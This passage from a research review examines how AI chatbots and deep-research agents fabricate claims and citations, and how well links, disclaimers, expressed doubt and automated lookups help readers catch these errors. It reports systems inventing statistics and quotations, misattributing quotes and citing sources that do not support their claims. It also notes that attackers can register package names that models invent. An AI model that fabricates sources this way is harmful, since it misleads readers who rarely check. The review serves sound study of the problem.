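MS-Agent had less than half of AI-Q's citation recall but probably invented fewer claims. Most of MS-Agent's errors were citation mistakes, and its reports sometimes cited its internal notes, which readers can't open. TrajectoryKit, which ran on a small model, repeatedly attached made-up statistics to real sources. A developer who looked only at recall would miss this difference between MS-Agent and TrajectoryKit, which need different repairs.

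The program traced 84.7% of AI-Q's errors to the orchestrator. This probably overstates the orchestrator's share, because the program stopped at the first mistake it found while working backward. If a researcher invented a claim and the orchestrator then dropped its citation, the program attributed the error only to the orchestrator. For the same reason, the estimates in the table may miss some hallucinations from earlier steps.

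The earlier agents made many mistakes. When Hirsch and colleagues tested AI-Q's agents separately, they found mistakes in 70.8% of the sentences sampled from its researcher agent. Mistakes were generally much less common in summaries of a single page. They appeared in 0.9% of sentences in MS-Agent's summaries and 14.9% in TrajectoryKit's, compared with 62.0% for AI-Q's search tool, which combined several pages. Different models wrote these summaries, so the number of pages may not explain the whole difference.

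### Whether quoting first helps

Repeated summaries introduce errors, so one remedy is to pass along the original wording. Hirsch and colleagues tried this with AI-Q on 50 questions. They replaced the researcher's notes to the orchestrator with exact extracts from the pages the notes had cited. In a separate test, they kept the notes but told the orchestrator not to use uncited information.

| Version of AI-Q | Citation recall | Citation precision |
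|---|---|---|
| Original | 64.5% | 87.6% |
| Exact extracts in place of notes | 69.7% | 94.1% |
| Instruction to use only cited information | 69.6% | 91.0% |

Both changes look useful, and neither noticeably reduced the quality of the reports. However, the standard errors for recall were three to four percentage points, so the gain of about five points could be partly due to chance. A one-sentence instruction also matched the extracts on recall, so the main evidence for extracts is their 6.5-point gain in precision.

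This only partly tested quoting first, because the orchestrator read exact extracts but could paraphrase them freely instead of having to build each sentence around a quotation. A stricter design might do better, or it might produce stilted answers that leave out anything not stated in a single passage.

A word-for-word check would at least address faulty quotations, which the EBU's journalists often found. Of the 1,053 answers containing direct quotations, 12% had significant problems with them. In an answer about a strike by refuse collectors in Birmingham, Perplexity invented two quotations and altered a third, changing a union leader's "savage pay cuts" to "drastic pay reductions". A program comparing the quotations with the cited articles would have rejected all three.

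The same program could miss a quotation credited to the wrong person. ChatGPT said Volodymyr Zelensky had described Ukraine's minerals deal as "balanced and fair", but the article it cited correctly attributed the quotation to his economy minister, Yulia Svyrydenko. Exact extracts can also mislead by leaving out their context. Hirsch and colleagues found that 3.8% of AI-Q's extracts and 6.4% of MS-Agent's did so.

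## Do readers open the sources, and does it help them?

Citations make an answer easier to check, because readers no longer have to find a source. They also make the answer look as if somebody has already checked it, which gives readers less reason to check it themselves. Adding citations could therefore raise or lower d, the share of fabrications that readers catch. To find out which, researchers have attached links to right and wrong answers, then recorded what people decided and whether they opened the links.

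### What links do to wrong answers

Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, tested 308 US adults on obscure factual questions, such as whether more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil. Each question had two possible answers, and fewer than half of the people in a pilot study picked the right one. Participants saw eight answers from a fictional chatbot, which was wrong half the time. An answer could come with a one-paragraph explanation, three links, both or neither. Participants could open the links, but the researchers asked them not to search the web themselves.

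| What came with Theta's answer | Agreed when Theta was right | Agreed when Theta was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% |
| Links | 73.4% | 68.2% |
| Explanation and links | 79.9% | 76.9% |

Explanations made people agree with Theta more often whether it was right or wrong, as written explanations did in Xu's skin cancer study. Links on their own did better. They raised agreement with right answers by six points and lowered agreement with wrong ones by ten. (People agreed more with bare wrong answers than with bare right ones, probably because the questions were hard and the wrong answers sounded more plausible.)

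Most chatbots explain their answers by default, so the effect of adding links to an explanation matters more in practice. Links reduced readers' agreement with wrong answers from 82.8% to 76.9%, so readers still agreed with more than three quarters of them.

Keeping the links and removing the explanation would help people catch more errors, but they would also reject some right answers. By these figures, the change raises people's overall accuracy only if the chatbot is right less than about 57% of the time. Few products are that unreliable on ordinary questions, so removing explanations is unlikely to be worthwhile unless missing an error does far more harm than rejecting a right answer.

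Links also made people more confident, even when Theta was wrong. Without an explanation, average confidence in their final answer rose from 4.92 to 5.43 on a seven-point scale. Some of that confidence was justified, because links helped some people find the right answer, but more than two thirds of the people shown links were still wrong. The share who wanted to ask a follow-up question after a wrong answer fell from 65% to 47% with links, and to 26% with both links and an explanation.

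After the experiment, 29 participants wrote that they had rejected Theta's answers when it gave no links. Someone who follows this rule will reject a correct answer without links and may accept a fabricated one with three.

### Whether irrelevant citations raise trust

If the mere presence of citations makes people trust an answer, irrelevant citations should raise trust too. In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025) had 303 people ask ChatGPT ten questions of their own. The answers had zero, one or five citations, depending on the participant's group. Some participants got links that a Google search had found for the answer, while others got links taken at random from other people's questions. Each citation appeared as a number, and participants saw the web address only if they hovered over it. They then rated their trust in the answer from 1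 to 10.

Trust averaged 7.73 without citations, 8.10 with one and 8.17 with five. The difference between one and five was not significant, so five citations seem to reassure people no more than one.

The paper's abstract reports that trust rose even when the citations were random, but the evidence for this is weak. In the researchers' regression, citations raised trust by 0.39 points, and making them random lowered it by 0.27. The net gain of about 0.13 points over no citations could easily be chance. The only direct comparison with uncited answers covers answers whose random citations participants had checked. Trust in those answers averaged 7.55, slightly but not significantly lower than for answers with no citations.

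Much of the gap in trust between random and relevant citations may come from chance differences between the groups. The two kinds of citation looked identical until someone moved the mouse over them, which participants did for fewer than 10% of answers. People who had checked a random citation also did not trust later answers less. The regression treats each person's ten ratings as if they came from ten different people, which makes chance differences look more significant than they are.

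A larger experiment also suggests the effect on trust is modest. Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026), in *When Should I Trust This?*, showed 5,151 people chatbot answers about gardening, mathematics or medicine, with various indicators of sources or confidence. The indicators slightly affected how people judged an answer, but this effect disappeared once people learned whether the answer was right. People were skeptical of medical answers whichever indicator they saw.

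Unlike the two experiments on trust, Kim's experiment measured whether people acted on a wrong answer, and the links reduced overreliance. But her links were real and mostly led to accurate pages, so her results don't show what happens when a wrong answer comes with fabricated or irrelevant sources.

### How often people open the links

Kim and colleagues found that participants opened at least one link in about 26% of the answers that had links. This varied widely between people, as 189 of the 308 never opened a link, while 45 opened at least one every time they could.

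Ouyang and Narechania (2026), in *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References*, asked 12 undergraduates to judge the accuracy of answers from nine chatbots. Even with this task, the students clicked on references less than 25% of the time on every system. The rate for ChatGPT, which got the most engagement, was about 12%. The students were still satisfied with most of the answers. ChatGPT averaged 9.5 references per answer, so opening them all would have taken much longer than reading the answer.

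People probably check more when someone is watching. In a preliminary study by Kim's team, 16 people thought aloud on a video call while using ChatGPT. They opened sources in 64% of the cases where it gave any.

Outside the laboratory, people click much less. Pew Research Center tracked the browsing of 900 US adults in March 2025. When a results page had a Google AI summary, they clicked a link in the summary on 1% of visits and an ordinary search result on 8%. When there was no summary, they clicked an ordinary result on 15% of visits. Many of these searches would not have needed checking, so the figures aren't directly comparable with those from the experiments.

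Readers who don't click a chatbot's links may still check its answers elsewhere. Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026), in *The Decision to Verify*, gave 199 people six multiple-choice questions and a chatbot that was wrong on half of them. A browser extension recorded the pages they visited. Participants opened about 2,000 pages outside AI tools, but the chatbot had linked to only about 1% of these, or roughly 20 visits for nearly 1,200 answers.

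The layout may explain part of this, because a button below the chatbot's answer opened a Google search for the question. Running a new search is also a sensible way to check, since it doesn't depend on the chatbot's choice of sources. But if most people who check do it this way, better links in the chatbot's answers will make little difference to them.

Whether someone checked depended mostly on the person. In Yazan's experiment, 82 people visited pages outside AI tools for all six questions, and 63 did so for none. People were less likely to check if they generally trusted chatbots, and somewhat more likely to if they thought a question was hard for a chatbot.

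Whether the chatbot was right made no detectable difference to how often readers checked its answers. This is a serious problem for any remedy that relies on readers' suspicion, because they weren't focusing their checks on the incorrect answers. Someone who checks a third of answers in this way will, on average, check only a third of the fabrications. Even if they recognized every one they checked, d would be no higher than 33%.

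People who agreed to install tracking software may not be typical, and some may have browsed in another window to avoid being tracked. In Warren and colleagues' survey of 1,000 US AI users, most said they verify answers at least some of the time. That is compatible with the low click rates, since "some of the time" can mean very rarely.

### What happens when people look

Opening a link helped Kim's participants, but they still usually answered incorrectly when Theta was wrong. When Theta gave a wrong answer with links, participants who opened at least one answered correctly 37.0% of the time, compared with 24.2% for those who opened none. When Theta gave a wrong answer without links, participants answered correctly 19.5% of the time. Those who opened a link also took about twice as long, 2.1 minutes instead of 1.1.

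The people who opened links chose to do so and may already have been more careful, so the 13-point difference could overstate the benefit of opening a link.

*Show me the evidence* (2026) suggests another explanation for Kim's results. Since people rarely clicked the links, the benefit may have come more from the credibility of the linked sources than from their contents. This is hard to reconcile with the finding that people accepted fewer of Theta's wrong answers when it gave links, because credible-looking links should have made them accept more.

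A rough calculation suggests that reading the sources helped. If the people who opened links would otherwise have done as badly as people without links, they account for a little over half of the improvement on wrong answers. The rest came from people who opened no links, and the experiment doesn't show why they improved.

Ding and colleagues also found that people who checked citations trusted the answers less. They interpret this using the philosopher Annette Baier's idea that trusting someone partly means not monitoring them. On this view, distrust leads to checking. But a participant could also have trusted an answer at first, then lowered the rating after seeing an irrelevant web address. "Checking" in this study meant only moving the mouse over a citation to see its address, so the study didn't test the effect of reading the page.

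Kim's data give some support to both explanations. Her participants rated how well Theta had justified each answer on a seven-point scale. Those who opened links rated right answers 0.25 points lower than those who didn't. Most of the links led to accurate pages, so reading them should not have made a right answer look worse. People with doubts were probably more likely to click. The gap was 0.79 points for wrong answers, which suggests that reading also lowered ratings when there was an error to find. Researchers would have to randomly assign who opens the source to settle the matter, and neither team did.

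If readers usually doubt a claim before they open its source, citations mostly help readers who are already suspicious. They help much less with a fluent error that raises no suspicion, because the reader never opens the link.

*Verbalized Uncertainty and Citation Match in LLM Question Answering*, a pilot study by Sohn, Hong and Park presented at a 2025 workshop, examined whether readers open sources and whether doing so helps them. Six people were given quiz answers with either a supporting source or a clearly unrelated one. Half of the answers also began with a phrase such as "I'm not sure". Participants opened the source 70% of the time when they saw such a phrase and 30% when they didn't. After opening it, they accepted 57.8% of the answers with a supporting source and 16.1% of those with an unrelated one.

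The result is encouraging because it suggests that ordinary readers notice when a source is unrelated to the answer. However, six people are too few to establish much, and the published rates are hard to reconcile. They imply that when participants did not open the source, they accepted nearly every answer with an unrelated source but only about 62% of answers with a supporting one. These two figures should be closer, because the two kinds of source should have looked much alike before participants opened them.

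An answer can also be correct even if its source is unrelated. Half of the answers in this pilot were correct, so people who rejected 84% of the answers with unrelated sources must have rejected many correct ones.

### When the page misleads

Visiting more web pages did not make Yazan and colleagues' participants more accurate, probably largely because of the choice of questions. The researchers picked questions on which web pages disagree, and the chatbot's wrong answer was the most common misleading one in the search results. For example, one question was which South American country has the most plant diversity after Brazil. The correct answer was Colombia, and the chatbot's wrong answer was Venezuela. Wikipedia's entry on megadiverse countries also lists Venezuela above Colombia, so a person who checked there would have found the same error.

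These questions are harder than most, but the problem also occurs elsewhere. Yazan and colleagues cite five experiments by Aslett and others, published in *Nature* in 2024, in which people searched online to evaluate news stories. Searching made them 18–22% more likely to rate false or misleading stories as true. Readers who can't tell reliable pages from unreliable ones can end up more convinced of a falsehood after searching.

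People who tended to consult a second AI tool, such as another chatbot or a search engine's AI summary, answered more accurately, and the researchers suggest this as an alternative way to check. But individuals were no more accurate on the questions where they consulted such tools more than usual. The difference in accuracy may therefore reflect the kind of person who seeks a second opinion, and the study doesn't show that telling everyone to seek one would help.

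Knowing about chatbots helped more than visiting more pages. People who reported more familiarity with terms such as "hallucination" and "retrieval-augmented generation" didn't check more often, but they did better when the chatbot was wrong, perhaps because they were better at judging what they found. People who felt familiar with the topic of a question did worse when the chatbot was wrong, so feeling familiar with a topic is a poor reason to skip a check.

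### When a citation helps someone who is not an expert

Whether a citation helps depends on what the reader finds after opening it. Some errors are obvious to anyone who looks, but spotting others takes knowledge that the reader may have hoped to get from the chatbot.

| What the reader finds | Can a non-expert recognize the problem? | Likely effect of opening the page |
|---|---|---|
| A plain fact that contradicts the answer | Usually, if they read the relevant passage | Corrects the error |
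| A page about something else | Yes | Arouses doubt, but doesn't show whether the answer is right |
| A relevant page that doesn't support the claim | Often not | May reassure the reader wrongly |
| A page that repeats the error | Only by finding a better source | Strengthens the error |

The conditions in Kim's experiment favored readers. The pages were real and mostly accurate, and the questions needed no special training. The question about Brazil, for example, only required comparing its population of about 213 million with South America's 440 million. Even so, most people who opened a link after a wrong answer failed to correct it. Opening sources probably helps less with technical material. Westlaw's tool, for instance, cited a Supreme Court ruling for the opposite of its holding. A layperson who opened that ruling would see the right case name and plenty of relevant-looking text, and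 might not notice the error.

None of these experiments gave non-experts a technical source that didn't quite support the claim. This gap is important because, in Jeong's biomedical test, some systems cited real sources for unsupported claims much more often than they invented sources.

Showing the evidence beside a claim should help readers more than a bare link, since they don't have to open a page and search it. *Linking Event-sequence Data Claims to Analytic Provenance in Chatbots* (2026) describes experiments with a chatbot that analyzes records of events over time. The chatbot's citations showed the steps and results of the analysis behind each claim. People who saw these citations rated correct claims as more accurate, and incorrect claims as less accurate, than people who saw no explanation.

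That works when the reader can follow the steps. A patient who sees a passage from a trial report quoted beside a medical claim could likewise spot an obvious mismatch, but might still not know that the trial excluded people with their condition, or that a later trial found the opposite.

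## Do disclaimers and expressed uncertainty make readers more careful?

Source links mostly help readers who already doubt an answer, and readers may have no reason to doubt a fluent fabrication. Developers try to create that doubt in three ways.

- A general disclaimer tells readers that the system can be wrong. ChatGPT's reads "ChatGPT can make mistakes. Check important info." The same words accompany right and wrong answers.
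- Expressed uncertainty attaches doubt to one answer, usually with a phrase such as "I'm not sure, but it seems".
- Highlighting marks individual words. Software colors the words to which the model gave a low probability when it wrote them.

A disclaimer is by far the easiest safeguard to add, because nobody has to work out which answers are likely to be wrong. For the same reason, readers can't use it to decide which answers to check.

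### Rejecting more answers or rejecting the wrong ones

Suppose a chatbot gives 100 answers, 80 right and 20 wrong. The company then adds a general warning, and readers become more cautious.

| | Without the warning | With the warning |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers accepted | 76 of 80 (95%) | 64 of 80 (80%) |
| Wrong answers accepted | 16 of 20 (80%) | 13 of 20 (65%) |
| Correct decisions in total | 80 | 71 |

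With the warning, readers reject 15 more of the 100 answers, 12 of them correct and 3 wrong. Wrong answers make up a fifth of these extra rejections, the same share as among all 100, so the warning has made readers more suspicious but no better at telling wrong answers from correct ones. Researchers who counted only the wrong answers would still report a success, because readers now catch 35% of them instead of 20%.

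A disclaimer could make readers less willing to accept any answer, which psychologists who study detection call a shift in response bias, or it could make them better at telling right answers from wrong ones, which they call a gain in sensitivity. A gain in sensitivity might leave readers accepting 75 right answers and only 8 wrong ones.

In this example, extra caution is still worthwhile if accepting a wrong answer does more than four times as much harm as losing a right one, which is plausible for drug doses but not for film recommendations. Readers also lose less if they look up the answers they doubt instead of discarding them. They would spend time on 15 extra lookups, but they would find 3 errors and keep the 12 right answers.

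An experiment can separate caution from discernment only if it includes both right and wrong answers. Several tests of disclaimers don't.

### Tests of general disclaimers

Kıyak, Coşkun and Budakoğlu (2026), in *'ChatGPT can make mistakes' warnings fail*, tested ChatGPT's own warning on 186 fourth-year medical students. The students diagnosed three written cases by choosing between two conditions. They then read an explanation, attributed to ChatGPT, of why the other condition was correct, and could change their diagnosis. Students randomly assigned to see the warning changed their diagnosis 15.9% of the time, compared with 15.3% for those who did not see it.

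This result does not fully support the claim in the paper's title. The 95% confidence interval for the odds ratio runs from 0.46 to 2.59, so the warning could have more than halved the odds of a change or more than doubled them. The students also gave ChatGPT's advice about half the weight that people gave to advisers in earlier research, so there was little reliance for a warning to reduce.

The result is also limited because the researchers wrote each case to fit both diagnoses, so a student who switched had not necessarily accepted an error, let alone a fabrication. The trial suggests that a warning has little effect on people who are already skeptical and are making a close call. It is weaker evidence of how a warning affects a reader who believes an invented fact.

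In *Countering AI-generated misinformation with pre-emptive source discreditation and debunking*, Spearing, Gile and colleagues (2025) had ChatGPT write a deliberately misleading, one-sided article in favor of trickle-down economics, the theory that tax cuts for companies and high earners benefit everyone. US adults read the article and then rated their agreement with statements about the theory. In the first experiment, with 603 people, those who saw ChatGPT's standard disclaimer after the article were no less influenced by the article than those who saw no disclaimer. The data favored no effect over an effect by nearly six to one.

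Some participants first read a longer warning, a 174-word passage explaining that AI systems repeat human biases and can't tell accurate information from inaccurate information. They trusted AI-generated information less, but the article still influenced them about as much. Trust and reliance are therefore different measures, and a company that surveys its users about trust may conclude that a warning works when their decisions haven't changed.

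The second experiment, with 620 people, dealt more directly with fabrication. The new article cited invented experts and statistics, including a fictional professor's finding that tax incentives had raised innovation by 30%. The warning passage told readers that AI tools can invent evidence and attribute it to a real or fake expert. Trust fell again. Reliance on the article also fell, but that drop could be due to chance (p = 0.071).

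The researchers suggest that readers knew too little economics to find the flaws, even once they were suspicious. But they measured agreement with a contested economic theory, on which many people already have political views. A warning might be more effective for a plain factual claim that readers have no stake in.

### General and specific warnings

In the second experiment, some participants read a 77-word note after the article. The note said that fact-checkers had found the article's evidence largely incorrect, and it listed criticisms of the theory. This specific correction significantly reduced the article's influence, although its effect was not significantly larger than that of the general passage. People who read both the passage and the note did not differ significantly from people who had never seen the misleading arguments.

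Someone has to find an error before writing such a note, so the note can't protect the first reader of a new fabrication. Warnings about the kinds of answer a system often gets wrong are more specific than a disclaimer but less specific than a correction. Blanchard and colleagues credit warnings of this kind, which describe a system's weak spots, with improving error detection. Ángel Cabrera, Adam Perer and Jason Hong tested such descriptions in 2023 and found that they helped in three different tasks. A legal tool could similarly warn that it often misses recent reversals, so that a lawyer knows to check for them.

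The reviewers found that general warnings had the weakest and most mixed effects of the interventions they examined, and that targeted warnings looked more promising. But the evidence for targeting is limited, because no study in the review compared how closely people scrutinized different kinds of content, such as quotations and summaries, within one experiment.

Labels that only identify a text as AI-generated have the same weakness as general disclaimers. Spearing and colleagues cite studies in which people rated headlines with such a label as less accurate, whether or not the headlines were true. In their own experiments, the misleading article influenced readers about equally whether the byline was "ChatGPT" or the name of an unknown human author.

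### A disclaimer compared with highlighting

Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024) provide the best evidence in favor of disclaimers in *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, which showed people both right and wrong advice. They recruited 400 people online to answer two difficult logic questions from the LSAT, the US law school admission test, and to estimate the number of chickpeas or jellybeans in two jars. Participants answered each question alone, read advice from GPT-4o, and answered again.

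One group saw the plain advice. A second saw the advice followed by a reminder to verify the information because the system might lack context. For a third group, the researchers colored the less probable words red or pink, using red for words to which GPT-4o had given a probability below about 37%. A fourth group read an argument that supported an answer without stating it, so they had to work out the recommendation themselves.

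The table gives results for the LSAT questions, counting only cases in which a participant's first answer differed from the advice.

| What participants saw | Followed right advice | Followed wrong advice |
|---|---|---|
| Plain advice | 66% | 56% |
| Disclaimer | 71% | 44% |
| Highlighted words | 52% | 38% |
| Argument without the answer | 58% | 37% |

People discerned better with the disclaimer, following more right advice and less wrong advice. With highlighting, they followed less of both. If people treated 80 right and 20 wrong answers this way, highlighting would lead them to follow about 11 fewer right answers and about 4 fewer wrong ones, much like the general warning in the invented example. But the drop in following right advice was not statistically significant, so the true loss may be smaller.

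The evidence that the disclaimer worked is weak. The researchers judged each intervention by how often people followed right advice divided by how often they followed wrong advice, and the disclaimer raised this ratio from 1.17 to 1.62 (p = 0.04). But they made about three dozen such comparisons, so one or two p-values would probably fall below 0.05 by chance. The result also comes from only two LSAT questions, and none of the interventions significantly improved the ratio for the jars.

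A higher ratio doesn't always mean people are better off, either. In the invented example, the ratio rises from 1.19 to 1.23 even though readers make nine fewer correct decisions.

Highlighting may confuse readers because a word's probability measures how predictable the wording was, which is only loosely related to truth. If "large" and "big" would fit equally well, the model gives each a modest probability, and the software may color a harmless word. Once a model has written the first half of an invented case name, the second half may have a high probability and stay uncolored. Participants who saw highlighting rated the advice as less accurate and less helpful than those who saw it without highlighting. Other designs may work better. Bo and colleagues cite an earlier study in which highlighting reduced overreliance when people searched for information.

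A classroom experiment gives disclaimers some further support. In *Disclosures & Disclaimers*, Bo, Kumar and colleagues gave students in a Canadian university database course a tutor built on GPT-4 in spring 2024. For some of the 199 students who completed the assignment, the tutor ended its replies with a reminder to check them. The students answered a hard question alone and then revised their answers with the tutor's help.

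The tutor handled the question badly. Students' marks fell by an average of 0.10 out of 1 after they consulted it, while their confidence rose by nearly a point on a seven-point scale. Marks fell by 0.05 among students who saw the reminders and by 0.14 among the others, but the difference was not quite statistically significant (p = 0.06). Students who saw the reminders also wrote longer messages to the tutor, perhaps because they were explaining their own reasoning or challenging its answers.

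When advice does more harm than good, anything that makes people ignore it will raise their scores. The classroom result therefore can't show whether the students spotted the bad advice or paid less attention to all the advice. However, the reminders were harder to overlook than the fixed line below a chat window, because the model wrote them as part of each reply and varied the wording.

None of these tests lasted long enough to show whether people stop noticing a disclaimer. Participants in the online experiment took a median of less than ten minutes and each saw four pieces of advice. Hospital staff who hear too many false alarms learn to ignore them, which is known as alarm fatigue. People who have seen the same disclaimer under hundreds of good answers may learn to ignore it too. The researchers expect disclaimers to work best for new users and short interactions.

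### Doubt about a single answer

*I'm Not Sure, But* (Kim, Liao and colleagues, 2024) tested the effect of expressing doubt about particular answers. The 404 US participants answered eight difficult yes-or-no medical questions and could use any resources they liked. Most also saw a fictional search engine's answers to the questions. The researchers had adapted these from answers Microsoft Copilot gave in July 2023, and four of the eight answers were wrong.

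Half of the answers in one group began with first-person doubt, such as "I'm not sure, but it seems", and half of those in another group began with impersonal doubt, such as "It's not clear, but it seems". The researchers assigned these phrases at random, so an answer with a doubtful opening was no more likely to be wrong than one without.

People who saw AI answers with doubt expressed in the first person answered 72.8% of questions correctly, compared with 63.9% for people who saw the same answers with no doubt expressed. People who saw impersonal doubt scored 67.9%, which was not a significant improvement over seeing no doubt. People with no AI answers did best, at 74.2%, because this AI system was right only half the time.

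The next table separates the questions that the system got right from those it got wrong. The figures are estimates from an exploratory analysis.

| What participants saw | Correct when the system was right | Correct when the system was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| No AI answer | 77.9% | 64.7% |
| AI answers, never with doubt | 88.5% | 33.0% |
| First-person group: answer without doubt | 92.2% | 43.6% |
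| First-person group: answer with doubt | 89.2% | 52.0% |
| Impersonal group: answer without doubt | 94.8% | 32.8% |
| Impersonal group: answer with doubt | 83.1% | 48.0% |

In the first-person group, expressed doubt lowered people's accuracy by 3 points when the system was right and raised it by more than 8 points when it was wrong. But nearly half still gave the wrong answer when the system did, despite seeing the doubtful phrase.

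Expressing doubt at random could help in this experiment because it led some people to look things up. Participants in the first-person group reported doing their own internet searches for 34% of the answers that expressed doubt and 23% of those that didn't. One participant wrote that they clicked links when the system seemed unsure and otherwise assumed it was right most of the time. That habit is dangerous because many fabrications come with no sign of doubt.

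People who saw the system express doubt in the first person were also less willing to use it again, while Spearing and colleagues found that ChatGPT's standard disclaimer did not significantly reduce trust in AI-generated information. A company that wants to keep its users therefore has a reason to prefer the notice that changes their behavior least.

### What people can tell from the wording

People may need expressed doubt because they are poor at judging from an answer's ordinary wording whether it is right. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) compared people's confidence in answers from GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and GPT-4o with the models' own probabilities. Newer models have since replaced all three. For multiple-choice questions, the researchers used the probability that the model gave to its chosen option. For short trivia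 answers, they asked the model whether its answer was true and used the probability it gave to "true". Across the experiments, 301 people read the models' explanations and estimated how likely each answer was to be right.

One measure, the area under the curve (AUC), is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer receives a higher confidence rating than a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing gives 50%. The models' probabilities scored 75% to 78%, while people who read the default explanations scored 59% to 60%. The explanations therefore conveyed little of the models' information about which answers were wrong.

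People became more confident as explanations grew longer, but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. The researchers varied the length from a bare statement of about nine words to a full explanation, which had a median of 115 words for GPT-3.5. People's AUC was 54% for long explanations and 57% for the bare statement, a difference that could be due to chance.

The researchers also had the models write explanations worded as "sure", "somewhat sure" or "not sure", and people's confidence followed the wording. Participants saw these phrases regardless of the model's actual probability. To estimate the effect of wording that matches the probability, the researchers kept only the judgments in which the two happened to match. Compared with people who had read default explanations, people in this subset had confidence closer to the answers' actual accuracy and were better at telling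 right answers from wrong ones. UC Irvine's (2025) summary of the study describes the wording as linked to the model's confidence, but the researchers simulated that link afterwards, and no participant used a system whose wording matched its probability throughout.

Matched wording helped participants judge the model's answers, but it did not make their own choices on the multiple-choice questions more accurate. Overall, they chose the model's answer 82% of the time. When they chose another, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right on 39% of those questions. They recognized a doubtful answer but had only their own knowledge to replace it with. Participants in the medical experiment could search the web, which probably explains why doubt improved their answers.

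### Why doubt has to match the errors

Two properties determine whether a model's expressed doubt is useful. Calibration means that stated confidence matches accuracy, so that about 70% of the answers given with 70% confidence are right. Researchers often measure the mismatch by sorting answers into groups with similar confidence and calculating the expected calibration error:

ECE = Σ (nₘ / N) × |confidenceₘ − accuracyₘ|

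Here nₘ is the number of answers in group m, N is the total number of answers, and the other two terms are the group's average confidence and the share of its answers that are right. Suppose a model gives 50 answers with 90% confidence and gets 70% of them right, then gives 50 more with 60% confidence and gets 60% right. Its error is 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.10.

The other property is discrimination, which is how well stated confidence separates right answers from wrong ones, as measured by AUC. A model that is right 80% of the time and labels every answer "80% sure" has a calibration error of zero, but its AUC is only 50% because the label never changes. A general disclaimer has the same limitation because it applies equally to every answer.

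The hypothetical chatbot with 80 right and 20 wrong answers shows the value of expressing doubt about wrong answers rather than right ones. Suppose it expresses doubt about 20 answers, and readers therefore reject half of those they would otherwise have accepted.

| Where the doubt falls | Doubtful answers that are right | Doubtful answers that are wrong | Right answers lost | Wrong answers stopped |
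|---|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 16 | 4 | about 8 | about 2 |
| Mostly on errors | 8 | 12 | about 4 | about 5 |

Like the general warning, random doubt leads readers to reject about four good answers for each bad one. The results of the medical experiment fit this. If people responded the same way to a more accurate system, random first-person doubt would reduce their overall accuracy once the system was right more than about 74% of the time. Even doubt expressed mostly about wrong answers leaves eight of them unmarked in this example, and readers may take the lack of doubt as a sign that those answers are correct.

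The researchers chose the phrases in both experiments, so the results don't show whether chatbots' own expressions of doubt match their errors. Kim and colleagues cite Mielke and colleagues, who found that models often used phrases such as "I'm not sure" and "obviously", but that these phrases matched the models' accuracy poorly. Zhou and colleagues found the same problem when they taught GPT-3 to express its confidence, especially with phrases suggesting high certainty. These models are now several generations old.

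More recent evidence shows that inconsistency between a model's answers is a useful sign of error, though not that chatbots tell users about it. Kalai and his co-authors had GPT-5 withhold answers that changed on a second attempt, and the published scores imply that about four fifths of the withheld attempts were wrong. A developer could have the model express doubt about such answers instead of withholding them. But a quarter of the remaining answers were also wrong, because a model can repeat the same error, and these would carry no warning.

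Chatbots can also adjust their caution to the urgency of a problem rather than the risk of error. Reis (2026), in *Disclaimers and Referral Patterns for Medical Advice Across Urgency Levels*, collected 908 answers to patients' questions from GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4, Grok 3 and DeepSeek-V3 in July 2025. The advice to see a professional became stronger as the patient's problem became more urgent, which is sensible. But 97% of the answers recommended a professional in some form, even though human raters had judged a third of the questions to be of low urgency. Reis didn't test whether the answers were right, so the strength of a referral may not help readers judge how far to trust the explanation that comes with it.

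### What a disclaimer does for liability

Companies may keep disclaimers for legal reasons even if readers ignore them. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, a Canadian tribunal rejected the airline's argument that it wasn't responsible for its chatbot's misleading answer because the chatbot was a separate entity.

The case doesn't settle whether a prominent warning beside the chatbot would have protected the airline. But an accurate page elsewhere on the site didn't protect it, so a line telling customers to check important information may not have either. Blanchard and colleagues conclude that disclosure appears to offer limited legal protection. Results will vary with the country, the contract and the kind of harm.

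A disclaimer may increase a professional's legal exposure, because it is harder to claim ignorance of a risk after a warning has appeared on the screen. In *Zhang v. Chen*, another Canadian case from 2024, a lawyer submitted citations that ChatGPT had fabricated in a child custody dispute. The court ordered the lawyer to pay costs and audit all their files. Courts in such cases have held lawyers responsible for failing to verify the citations.

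Several students in the classroom experiment asked for citations to the course material or a guarantee from the instructor that the tutor was reliable, and one wanted any mistakes copied from the tutor to count against the tutor. Bo and colleagues take this as a sign that casual users are reluctant to do the checking that disclaimers leave to them.

A company's advertising can also weaken the effect of its disclaimers. DoNotPay, a US company, marketed its chatbot as equivalent to a human lawyer without evidence for the claim. In January 2025, a final order from the Federal Trade Commission required it to pay $193,000.

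## How much can be caught without a human reader?

Links, disclaimers and expressions of doubt leave the checking to readers, who do little of it. A program can check every claim in every answer, even when no reader is suspicious. Its usefulness depends on how many fabrications it finds and how many sound claims it rejects. The most reliable checks compare an answer with a record outside the model, such as a library catalog or the text of a ruling. Checks that depend on a model's judgment are less reliable.

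### Looking up papers, cases and packages

To look up a paper, a program extracts the title, authors, year and any identifier from the reference, searches databases such as Crossref and OpenAlex, and compares the best match with the reference. Court rulings can be simpler to look up because a citation such as 505 U.S. 833 gives a volume, series and page. The program can retrieve the ruling that starts there and confirm that it is *Planned Parenthood v. Casey*. For a software package, it searches the registry that programmers install packages from.

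Looking up a package name in a registry shows almost conclusively whether the package exists there, because nobody can install a package from a registry that doesn't contain it. But an attacker can register a name that models often invent and publish harmful code under it, and the lookup will then succeed.

Databases of papers and rulings have gaps, so a failed lookup does not prove that a source was fabricated. Few rulings by US state trial courts appear in them, for example. When Rao and Callison-Burch requested bibliographic records for 1,131 versions of real papers, their lookup tool returned a valid record for 84% overall but only 49% in medicine, where paywalls interfered. A program that treated every failed lookup as a fabrication would have rejected about half of the real medical papers.

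In July 2026, Badalova and Mayr measured false alarms in a review of five tools for detecting fabricated citations. They ran the tools on 104 references from three documents. They had already checked the references by hand and found 33 of them invented or otherwise faulty.

| Tool | Bad references caught (of 33) | Real references wrongly flagged (of 71) |
|---|---|---|
| RefChecker | 32 | 36 |
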